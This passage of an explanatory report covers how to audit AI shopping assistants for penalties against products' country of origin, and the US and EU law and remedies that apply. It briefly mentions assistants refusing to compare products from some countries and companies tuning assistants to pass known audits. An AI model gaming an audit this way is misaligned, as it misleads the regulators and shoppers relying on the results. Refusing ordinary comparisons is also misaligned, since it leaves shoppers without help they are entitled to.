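| 10% | €44.10 | 54% |

The share passes 50% somewhere between the last two rows. Assuming a straight line between them, the discount at that point is

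$$5 + 5 \times \frac{50 - 42}{54 - 42} \approx 8.3\%.$$

The penalty is therefore worth about 8.3% of the price, or €4.08. If only the ratio of the two prices matters, making the German kettle 9.1% more expensive would have the same effect. Researchers should state which price they changed, because 8.3% and 9.1% describe the same penalty.

The straight line is only an approximation. In Chu and Hou's trials, the invented brand's share jumped from around 5% to at least 64% with the smallest advantage they tested. If the Chinese kettle's share stayed at 42% until the discount reached 9% and then jumped, the 8.3% estimate would be too low. Adding trials at discounts of 6, 7, 8 and 9% would show where the share rises.

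A discount can also count against a product. Some models in ACES passed over the cheapest of several identical products, with explanations that the low price might be a pricing error or that the standard price was preferable. Another set of trials should therefore give both kettles the same country label and discount one of them. If the model doesn't reliably choose the cheaper one, its response to the discounted Chinese kettle is hard to interpret.

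These trials also measure the model's sensitivity to price, which affects every price-equivalent. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose it only 1% of the time, while Amazon's Nova Micro chose it 44% of the time. Because Nova Micro responds so little to price, it would take a very large discount to offset even a slight bias against a label. So a model with a larger price-equivalent than another isn't necessarily more biased against the country.

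### Estimating the penalty with a choice model

The price sweep needs a separate set of trials for every country and discount. A choice model can estimate the same quantity from pages on which countries, prices and positions all vary at once, as in ACES. As in the vaccine study, each product gets a score, called its utility. With invented values for price and origin, the utility of product $j$ could be

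$$U_j = -4\ln(p_j) - 0.4\,C_j + \text{other terms},$$

where $p_j$ is the price and $C_j$ is 1 for a Chinese label and 0 for a German one. The other terms cover things like rating, reviews and position. The chance of choosing product $j$ is $e^{U_j}$ divided by the sum of $e^{U_k}$ over all the products on the page.

For two kettles that differ only in their labels, everything except the origin term cancels. The Chinese kettle's share is

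$$\frac{e^{-0.4}}{1 + e^{-0.4}} \approx 0.40,$$

so the choices split about 40 to 60. To restore an even split, a discount $d$ has to add 0.4 to the Chinese kettle's utility:

$$-4\ln(1 - d) = 0.4, \qquad d = 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

On a €49 kettle, this is about €4.66. The calculation works for labels that help and labels that hurt, if the pages include both higher and lower prices. The ACES researchers calculated the money value of the "Sponsored" tag in the same way.

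Penalties in percentage points are also hard to compare between pages under the choice model. The origin term of −0.4 lowers the Chinese kettle's share by 10 points on a page of two. On a page of eight, a kettle that had a 10% share with a German label would fall to about 7% with a Chinese one, a loss of 3 points. The discount needed to offset the label is 9.5% in both cases.

The discount depends on what the assistant is told about the shopper. The price weight, −4 above, was about −1.6 for GPT-4.1 in ACES. It became −9.2 when the prompt told the model to ignore position and said that the user was price sensitive. If the origin term were −0.4 in both cases, the discounts would be about 22% and 4%. An auditor should publish the price and origin terms along with the discount, so that readers can see which term changed.

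A choice model assumes that each further price cut keeps making a product more attractive. Cherep and colleagues found instead that being clearly cheaper mattered a lot, but cutting the price further added little. A direct price sweep would reveal errors from this assumption, so it makes sense to use the choice model for the whole range of countries and then check the largest penalties with a sweep.

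### Repeating the audit with complete quality data

The second round keeps the same kettles, prices and labels but adds independent laboratory results to both listings, to see how much of the penalty disappears. The results might cover failure rate over three years, boiling time, noise and outer-wall temperature.

To compare the two rounds, let $T$ be 1 on pages with laboratory results and 0 on the others. The origin part of the utility becomes

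$$\gamma\,C_j + \delta\,C_j T.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the effect of the Chinese label in ordinary listings, and $\gamma + \delta$ is its effect when the results are present. If $\gamma$ is −0.4 and $\delta$ is 0.3 (again invented), the effect shrinks to −0.1. The Chinese kettle's share rises from 40% to 47.5%, and the matching discount falls from 9.5% to 2.5%. That would mean most of the original penalty came from guesses about quality.

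A penalty that stays the same in the second round points to prejudice only if the model takes the laboratory results into account. Some pairs should therefore have different results, such as failure rates of 2% and 10%, to check that the model picks the better kettle.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, offer a way to prepare products that differ in quality. They had one model write descriptions of five versions of each of 100 products, with price and quality rising gradually. A second model scored the descriptions from 0 to 100, and the researchers checked a tenth of the scores by hand. Doubling the ratio of the better product's score to its rival's raised the better product's share by 44 percentage points on average. So models can respond strongly to a description of quality, even without a brand name.

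The laboratory results may also change how the language model weighs price, or make its choices more consistent, which would scale up every coefficient in the choice model. The auditor should therefore fit a separate price term for each round and compare the matching discounts, not just $\gamma$ and $\gamma + \delta$.

A remaining penalty doesn't prove prejudice, since the model may discount the results or give weight to something they leave out. A third version could attribute the same numbers to the seller to test whether the source matters. The auditor could also test a product whose quality hardly depends on the factory, such as a box of plain paper clips. A large penalty there would be much harder to explain as a sensible guess about quality.

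### How many trials to run

Suppose the Chinese kettle's true share at equal prices is 45% instead of 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the audit needs roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55}\right)^2}{(0.50 - 0.45)^2} \approx 780$$

independent trials. A share of 40% would take only about 190, and a share of 48% about 4,900.

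Asking about the same pair of kettles 780 times doesn't provide 780 independent trials. It gives a precise answer for that pair, but another pair might give a different one. If $N$ is the total number of trials, $m$ the number per pair and $\rho$ the correlation between trials on the same pair, the effective number is about

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ (an invented value), 78 trials on each of ten pairs provide only as much information as about 48 independent trials, and no amount of repetition on those pairs would raise that above 50. Running each of the four page versions once on 312 pairs takes 1,248 trials and is equivalent to about 780 independent ones. Extra effort should therefore go into finding more products, which could include toasters and lamps if the shop doesn't sell enough kettles.

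The size of an effect can vary a great deal between products, and an average can hide this. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of headphones, but a claim that the headphones were a best seller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth 10% of the price for one pair and more than 26% for another. For Claude Sonnet, the same claim was worth 1.8% when they pooled the pairs, but the median across pairs was 10%.

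An audit should publish the range across products as well as the average. To estimate the average's margin of error, the auditor can draw whole pairs at random, with replacement, and recalculate the matching discount. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval, which may be too narrow if there are only a few pairs.

Testing more countries makes false alarms more likely. If an audit compares ten countries with Germany at the 5% significance level and the labels have no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), treating the comparisons as independent. Comparing 20 countries with one another makes 190 pairs, of which nine or ten, on average, would look significant by chance.

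When an auditor tests ten countries, Holm's correction limits the risk of mistaking chance for a penalty. The auditor sorts the results by p-value, which measures how easily chance alone could produce a gap at least that large. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. The auditor stops at the first that fails and treats that result and all later ones as inconclusive. The correction makes real penalties harder to detect, especially when many countries are tested, so it's better to choose a few in advance than to test every country in the catalogue.

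Measuring an origin penalty costs little when the listings are plain text. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, sent 4,800 requests about products to two small OpenAI models for an estimated $1.11. An audit with 1,248 trials at each of three discounts, run once with laboratory results and once without, would need 7,488 requests per pair of countries. Large models cost more, and agents that browse whole pages cost even more.

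### Wording, language and model updates

The wording of the shopper's request can change the results. Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that on average they were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the situation suggested pleasure rather than practicality. Presenting the purchase as a treat instead of an ordinary one had the largest effect. A German label might help a product more when the shopper wants a treat than when they are replacing a broken kettle, so an audit should either use one neutral request throughout or vary the situation on purpose.

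Even small changes in a question's wording can change the measured effect. Buecheler and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question in four ways, and the value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% of the price. The ranking of claims by strength was more stable than the percentages. The difference between 8.3% and 9.5% in the kettle examples would mean little if it came from a single wording.

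*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that the language of the prompt changed how favourably 14 models treated China and France. All four Chinese-made models became less favourable to China when the prompt was in French. This result concerns attitudes to countries, not products, but it is reason enough to run the audit separately in each language the shop's customers use.

A model update can change the results even if the shop stays the same. While the ACES researchers were writing up their work, Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The preview slightly favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the final version favoured the top row. The model's most frequent choices of office lamp and toilet paper also changed.

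A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Between August and September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew significantly, with the odds of choosing a product in that row rising from 1.4 to 1.9 times the odds for the bottom row. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

If an audit tested Chinese labels in August and Vietnamese ones in September, such a change could look like a difference between the countries. Gupta reduced this risk by requesting dated versions of both models, alternating requests between them and recording which version answered. An origin audit can likewise test all the countries and controls in a mixed, random order. Repeating a fixed set of a few hundred trials every month would show when the old results no longer apply.

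The auditor should also count failed requests as a separate outcome, as Gupta did, instead of leaving them out. A model might refuse to compare products when one comes from a particular country, and excluding those refusals would hide one of the effects the audit is meant to measure.

### Testing a live assistant

Outsiders can't see the hidden instructions of a retailer's assistant, choose its model version or control which products it retrieves. They also can't put a false country on a real listing, because that would mislead customers. They can still test the assistant in several ways.

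The simplest method is to paste two complete listings for invented brands into the shop's chat and ask which product is better, then swap the origin labels in a new conversation. This tests the retailer's instructions and filters along with the underlying model, but not the search that normally decides which products the assistant considers. The assistant may also look up the brands and find that they don't exist.

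If a shopping agent works through the user's own browser, software like ABxLab can change the country on a real product page before the agent reads it. Other customers still see the true listing. The trial has to end before the agent pays. This method doesn't work for assistants, such as Alexa for Shopping, that read the catalogue on the retailer's servers.

An auditor can ask the assistant ordinary questions about kettles and record the true origin of every product it recommends or leaves out. The auditor can then compare the two groups statistically, adjusting for price, rating and reviews. Like the brand audits, this gives weaker evidence than a label swap, but it records where each product is made instead of where the brand has its headquarters.

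Żatuchin kept his ChatGPT account empty during his tests, a precaution taken from audits of search engines. He cites a 2013 study in which about 11.7% of Google results differed between otherwise identical users. An auditor should therefore ask some identical questions from two fresh accounts at the same time. If the recommendations differ as much between accounts as they do between countries of origin, the apparent origin effect may be noise.

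The auditor should count refusals separately, because the Columbia tests suggest that an assistant may block a question about one country and answer the same question about another. The auditor should therefore include some conversations that mention a country and some that do not, and analyse the two sets separately.

A cooperating seller could provide the best test. Some companies make the same product in two countries, so they could publish two truthful listings with the same price, photographs and description. New listings with no reviews would avoid differences in reputation, at least at first. The two factories might still differ in quality, but independent tests could check that. The seller would also need to repeat the test with several products, just as 780 questions about one kettle aren't enough.

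## When a shopping assistant may weigh origin: fairness, law and remedies

Suppose an audit finds that a Chinese label counts against a €49 kettle by the equivalent of €4.08, as in the invented price sweep. Whether that is unfair depends on what the shopper asked for and how much the label adds to the information in the listing.

### Reasons to use the label

The simplest justification for weighing origin is that the shopper asked the assistant to. Bartholomew (2026) points out in *What we lose when AI does our shopping* that many people buy fair-trade coffee or cruelty-free cosmetics to act on their values. Choosing goods by country can serve the same purpose. An assistant that ignored such a request would be putting its developer's values ahead of the shopper's. The shopper's reason may be patriotism, a boycott or plain dislike, but a human salesperson wouldn't normally demand to know it.

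A guess about what the shopper would want is a much weaker justification. A real shopper like the simulated Michael might never learn that his assistant had inferred that he disliked Chinese goods because he liked durable ones.

Even without a request, the label may carry information that the listing lacks. How useful it is depends on the concern.

| What the shopper cares about | What the label can add | What would be better evidence |
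|---|---|---|
| Import duty on a parcel from abroad | The country that usually determines the rate | The final price with duty included |
| Safety | The record of that country's kettles, if anyone has measured it | A safety certificate or recall notice for this model |
| Repair | Very little, since the brand or seller usually arranges repairs | The guarantee and the location of the service centre |
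| Working conditions | National laws and averages | An inspection of the factory and its suppliers |

The case for weighing origin is strongest for import duty, because customs rates depend on a product's legal country of origin. But if a local shop has already imported the kettle, the shop's price includes the duty, and rating the kettle lower because of tariffs would count them twice.

Safety records are easy to misread. If 80% of recalled kettles and 80% of all kettles sold came from China, the recalls would not show that Chinese kettles were less safe than others.

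A country can be too broad a category for judging working conditions. A US law presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, but a "Made in China" label doesn't name the region. The label on a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton may not mention China.

### Reasons not to, and a test on one kettle

The main objection is that a national average is a poor description of any one maker. The earlier kettle example assumed that 15% of kettles from one country fail within three years, against 10% from another. Suppose these are China and Germany, that every German maker has the same 10% rate, and that Chinese makers vary. Three quarters of them have a failure rate of 8% and the rest 36%, which gives the average of 15% if they all sell equally many kettles:

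$$0.75 \times 8\% + 0.25 \times 36\% = 15\%.$$

A shopper who knows only the label should still prefer the German kettle, because it is less likely to fail. But three out of four Chinese makers produce a better kettle than the Germans, and they lose the sale because of the fourth.

The same numbers limit how large a reasonable penalty can be. If a failure costs the shopper the full €49, the extra 5 percentage points of risk cost €2.45 on average, or less if the guarantee covers some failures. A €4.08 penalty is therefore at least €1.63 too high on reliability grounds, and even someone who accepts the use of national averages should object to it.

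People have always judged goods this way, but an assistant can do it on a larger scale. Suppose a million people choose between the two kettles on their own and 45% pick the Chinese one. Good Chinese makers then get sales and reviews, which help later shoppers identify them. If all million instead follow an assistant that decides every near-tie against the Chinese kettle, nobody buys or reviews one, so the assistant never receives the evidence that would correct its estimate. Chu and Hou's trials with skincare brands showed that such uniform behaviour is realistic.

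Assistants also rely on averages when they use price or brand as a sign of quality, but a maker has more control over those than over its country of origin. It can lengthen its guarantee or build a reputation, while moving a factory to Germany to change the label is rarely practical.

Whether the assistant may weigh origin therefore depends largely on how easily it can get better evidence. If it can find an independent test of this kettle with one search, there is little excuse for using the national average. If nothing else is available, a small penalty based on real failure rates seems defensible, provided the assistant tells the shopper about it. A penalty based on the model's vague impression of Chinese goods is harder to defend, because nobody has checked that the impression is true.

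### US law on origin claims

US law requires claims of American origin to be true, but it leaves shops and their assistants largely free to decide how much weight to give a product's origin.

A "Made in USA" claim with no qualification must meet the FTC's "all or virtually all" standard. Under FTC staff guidance, final assembly and all significant processing must take place in the United States, and any foreign content must be negligible. A part isn't negligible just because it is cheap. A watch built in Nevada from mostly American parts probably fails the test if it has a cheap Swiss movement, because it can't tell the time without the movement. An American kettle with an imported heating element would presumably fail for the same reason.

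Because customs officials use a less demanding test, some products need no foreign mark but still don't qualify as "Made in USA". The guidance gives the example of a treadmill that a company assembles in the United States from almost entirely imported parts. The assembly counts as a substantial transformation under customs rules, and "Assembled in U.S.A." would be a fair description, but "Made in USA" would not. An assistant therefore can't treat a product as American-made just because it has no foreign mark. An American brand name isn't normally an origin claim either, according to the guidance, so recommending an American brand doesn't satisfy a request for American-made goods.

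The FTC set out this policy in 1997. In 2021 it turned the standard into a regulation for labels, and violators can face civil penalties. The regulation, *Made in USA Labeling* (2021), is in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, and was still in force in July 2026. It also covers a "seal, mark, tag, or stamp" in online sales material. A sentence in a chatbot's answer doesn't fit that description well, but the FTC's general ban on deception covers express and implied origin claims in any form of marketing. It is less clear whether a retailer would be liable if its assistant repeated a seller's false claim in good faith.

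President Trump's executive order of 13 March 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Truthful Advertising of Products Claiming To Be Made in America* (2026), directs the FTC to prioritise cases about false claims and to "consider" proposing a rule under which an online marketplace might break the law if it has no procedures for verifying origin claims. The order keeps the existing standard, but it could move some of the checking from sellers to marketplaces, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit observes in *Unpacking the White House's Executive Order on U.S. Origin Claims*.

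In April the FTC announced settlements with three companies. TouchTunes, which assembled electronic dartboards in the United States with imported chips, cameras and screens, agreed to provide $625,000 in consumer redress, then the largest amount in a case under the 2021 rule. Another settlement was with sellers of patriotic flag products, some of which the FTC said were wholly imported from China. On 17 November the agency filed a case against Elk River, an Alabama maker of safety harnesses, over imported parts that the FTC considers essential, according to *FTC harness case shows what companies need to substantiate* (Nordqvist, 2026).

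All four cases are against companies that marketed their own products. The marketplace rule was only a possibility in July, when the law firm Crowell & Moring discussed it in *Made in the USA?*, and the FTC doesn't appear to have proposed one since. Such a rule could give assistants more reliable data on origin. It could also lead marketplaces to remove claims they can't cheaply verify, which would leave assistants with less data.

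In January 2025, US Senators Baldwin and Scott introduced the *Country Of Origin Labeling Online Act* (2025), usually called the COOL Online Act. It would require shops to state conspicuously online a product's country of origin and the country where its seller has its main place of business. This would help shoppers and models tell the two apart.

The bill covers only goods that customs law already requires to carry a foreign-origin mark, and it exempts food, used goods and sellers with less than $20,000 in annual sales and fewer than 200 transactions. Retailers could rely on what their suppliers told them. If factories in several countries made identical versions of a kettle, the product page would list all those countries. A label such as "China or Vietnam" would not show which kettle the shopper would receive, so an assistant that marked the product down for one country could be penalizing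 a kettle made in the other.

The Senate bill hadn't moved since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, according to a June 2026 copy of *COOL Online Act* (2025), a page on the unofficial tracker Congress Docket. Two representatives introduced a House version, the *Country Of Origin Labeling Online Act* (2026), in May 2026, and it went to three committees. Neither bill appears to have had a vote, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The Senate passed an earlier version as part of a larger bill, according to a summary by the Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin (2023).

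### European rules on the ranking itself

Article 27 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that selects or orders items for users. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Recommender systems* that this covers how platforms rank and display products. Platforms must also describe any options users have to change those parameters.

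The explanation required by Article 27 probably wouldn't reveal an origin penalty. A marketplace could truthfully list relevance, price and customer ratings as its main parameters while its language model also rated kettles lower for being made in China. The company might not have chosen that behaviour or even know about it, and it can't explain a penalty it hasn't found.

Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, must meet stricter duties. Article 34 of the DSA requires them to assess "systemic risks" from their services, including harm to consumer protection and to the right not to suffer discrimination. In this assessment, they must consider how their recommender systems are designed. Article 35 then requires them to reduce the risks they find. These two articles cover only the very large services, while Article 27 applies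 to online platforms generally (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

| Service | Article 27: explain the ranking | Articles 34 and 35: assess and reduce systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's marketplace in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| A smaller marketplace with outside sellers | Yes, unless the company is small enough to be exempt | No |
| A shop that sells only its own stock | Generally no | No |
| ChatGPT | Doubtful, because the EU classes it as a search engine | Yes, from the turn of the year |
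| Amazon's and Walmart's assistants in the United States | No | No |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot, and gave it four months to comply, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Lawyers had disagreed over whether a service that writes its own answers counts as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it should. But a chatbot can recommend a kettle from memory, without searching, and it isn't obvious that rules written for search engines cover such a recommendation.

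Article 34 doesn't mention product origin, so even where it applies, a regulator would have to argue that an origin penalty was a systemic risk. Consumer protection looks like the more promising basis. If an assistant regularly steered people to a €49 kettle when an equally good one cost €45, those who followed its advice would overpay by €4. Evidence of such steering would have to come from an audit like the one in the previous section.

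Very large services must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, according to a European Parliament summary of the law. This could protect someone like Michael from inferences based on past purchases, but it wouldn't remove an origin penalty that the model applies for every user.

### Discrimination law and trade law

Discrimination law protects people rather than products. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, for example, bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services. An origin label doesn't show the ethnicity of anyone involved. An assistant that marked down Chinese-made products would penalize a German family that owned a factory in Shenzhen as much as its Chinese competitors.

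The law becomes relevant when an assistant treats people differently, for example by offering worse products to users with Turkish names or ranking a Berlin seller lower because the seller's name sounds Nigerian. A seller could also argue that a penalty on Chinese goods is indirect discrimination because it falls mainly on Chinese traders. That argument would be hard to make under the directive, which does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality.

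Trade law mostly binds governments. Under World Trade Organization rules, a member's laws may not treat imported goods less favourably than similar domestic ones, but the rules don't stop a private company's assistant from favouring German kettles. They would apply if a government ordered assistants to put domestic products first.

Trade law can also limit the remedies. The United States once required shops to label the origin of beef, but Congress repealed the requirement after an adverse trade ruling in Geneva, according to *Label Our Beef*, a Farm Action petition to restore the labels. In 1985 the European Court of Justice ruled against a British order that made shops show the origin of certain goods, including domestic electrical appliances. The court reasoned that such marks let shoppers act on their prejudices against foreign products. A European version of the COOL Online Act that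 covered goods from other EU countries would face the same objection.

### Possible remedies and their costs

Nobody appears to have measured how far any remedy reduces an origin penalty. The closest tests changed something else.

| Remedy | Main cost | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the origin field from the model | The assistant can't answer questions about origin | Models rated political texts with and without the author's country |
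| Tell the model to ignore origin | Low, but it may not work | Models in a mock shop received an instruction to ignore position |
| Supply fuller quality data | Independent testing, which is expensive for small makers | Models forecast share prices with and without Chinese news |
| Ask the shopper | An extra question that may make origin seem important | None on a shopping assistant |
| Publish audit results | Regular testing, and companies may tune their models to pass | EU risk reports and audits, which aren't specific to origin |

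Hiding the origin field should work best when origin appears nowhere else. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, a text's stated author could lower a model's agreement only because the prompt included it. Origin is harder to remove from a shop's listings, since the brand and the reviews can also point to a country. Hiding origin also prevents the assistant from noticing contradictions, such as a title that says "Made in USA" when the specifications say "imported". The assistants that Meyer and Harris tested could notice this.

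A shop could avoid some of these drawbacks by ranking in two steps. The model would first compare the kettles without seeing their origin, and a second step would restore the origin field and apply any request the shopper had made. "Only German kettles, please" would still work, and a shopper who hadn't mentioned a country would get a ranking made without the label. Ranking this way would take more computing and slow the answer.

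A one-line instruction to ignore origin may not work. In the ACES mock shop, telling models to ignore a product's place on the page barely reduced position bias in two of the three models. Origin might be easier to ignore because it is a plain fact in the text, or harder because it also affects what the model assumes about quality. The instruction should at least make an exception for shoppers who bring up a country themselves.

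If the penalty comes from missing information, fuller quality data is the most attractive remedy. It would do little against some of the other four causes, such as a retailer's rule. In Cao and colleagues' study, adding summaries of Chinese news removed the significant gap between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's forecasts, so the right facts can correct a model's mistaken assessment of foreign firms. It is unknown whether adding a kettle's test results would have the same effect.

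If manufacturers have to pay for the test, small ones will pay more per kettle. For a test costing €6,000 (an invented figure), a manufacturer that sells 200,000 kettles would pay 3 cents per kettle, while one that sells 1,000 would pay €6. The small manufacturer would lose less by accepting the €4.08 penalty. Unless a shop or consumer organisation paid for the tests, this remedy could help large Chinese manufacturers and leave small ones no better off.

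Asking shoppers whether origin matters to them respects the wish for control that Bartholomew describes. Trust and satisfaction fall when people can't understand the reasoning behind a recommendation, and in one study travellers deliberately chose options that didn't match their stated preferences after learning that their choices were predictable. But a question such as "Do you mind if it's made in China?" could create a concern the shopper didn't have before. Samiee and colleagues make the same criticism of surveys on origin.

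An assistant could rank the kettles once with the origin field and once without it. If the same kettle came first both times, the assistant would not need to ask the shopper about origin. If a different kettle came first, the assistant could explain that the choice depended on the country of manufacture and let the shopper decide.

India is leaving shoppers to decide whether origin matters. From 1 July 2027, online shops there must offer a filter that lets people search and sort imported products by country of origin, according to the rule's text in World Trade Scanner's *Mandatory Country-of-Origin Filter for Imported Products*. The government had planned to start a year earlier. The rule covers product listings, though, so a shop could comply and still have an assistant that penalises products for their origin label in conversation.

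Published audits would give shoppers, sellers and regulators something to act on, though they wouldn't change a model directly. Amazon already publishes risk assessments and outside audits under the DSA, as Scott (2025) notes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. Adding an origin test would cost little compared with the rest of that work. A result such as "a Chinese label costs a kettle €4.08" would also be easier to understand than most documentation of machine-learning systems. The law firm Freshfields warns in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that such documentation is often hard to interpret on its own.

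A company that knew the test in advance could train its assistant to treat those kettles equally, so auditors would have to publish their method and results but keep some of the products, countries and questions secret until the test was over.
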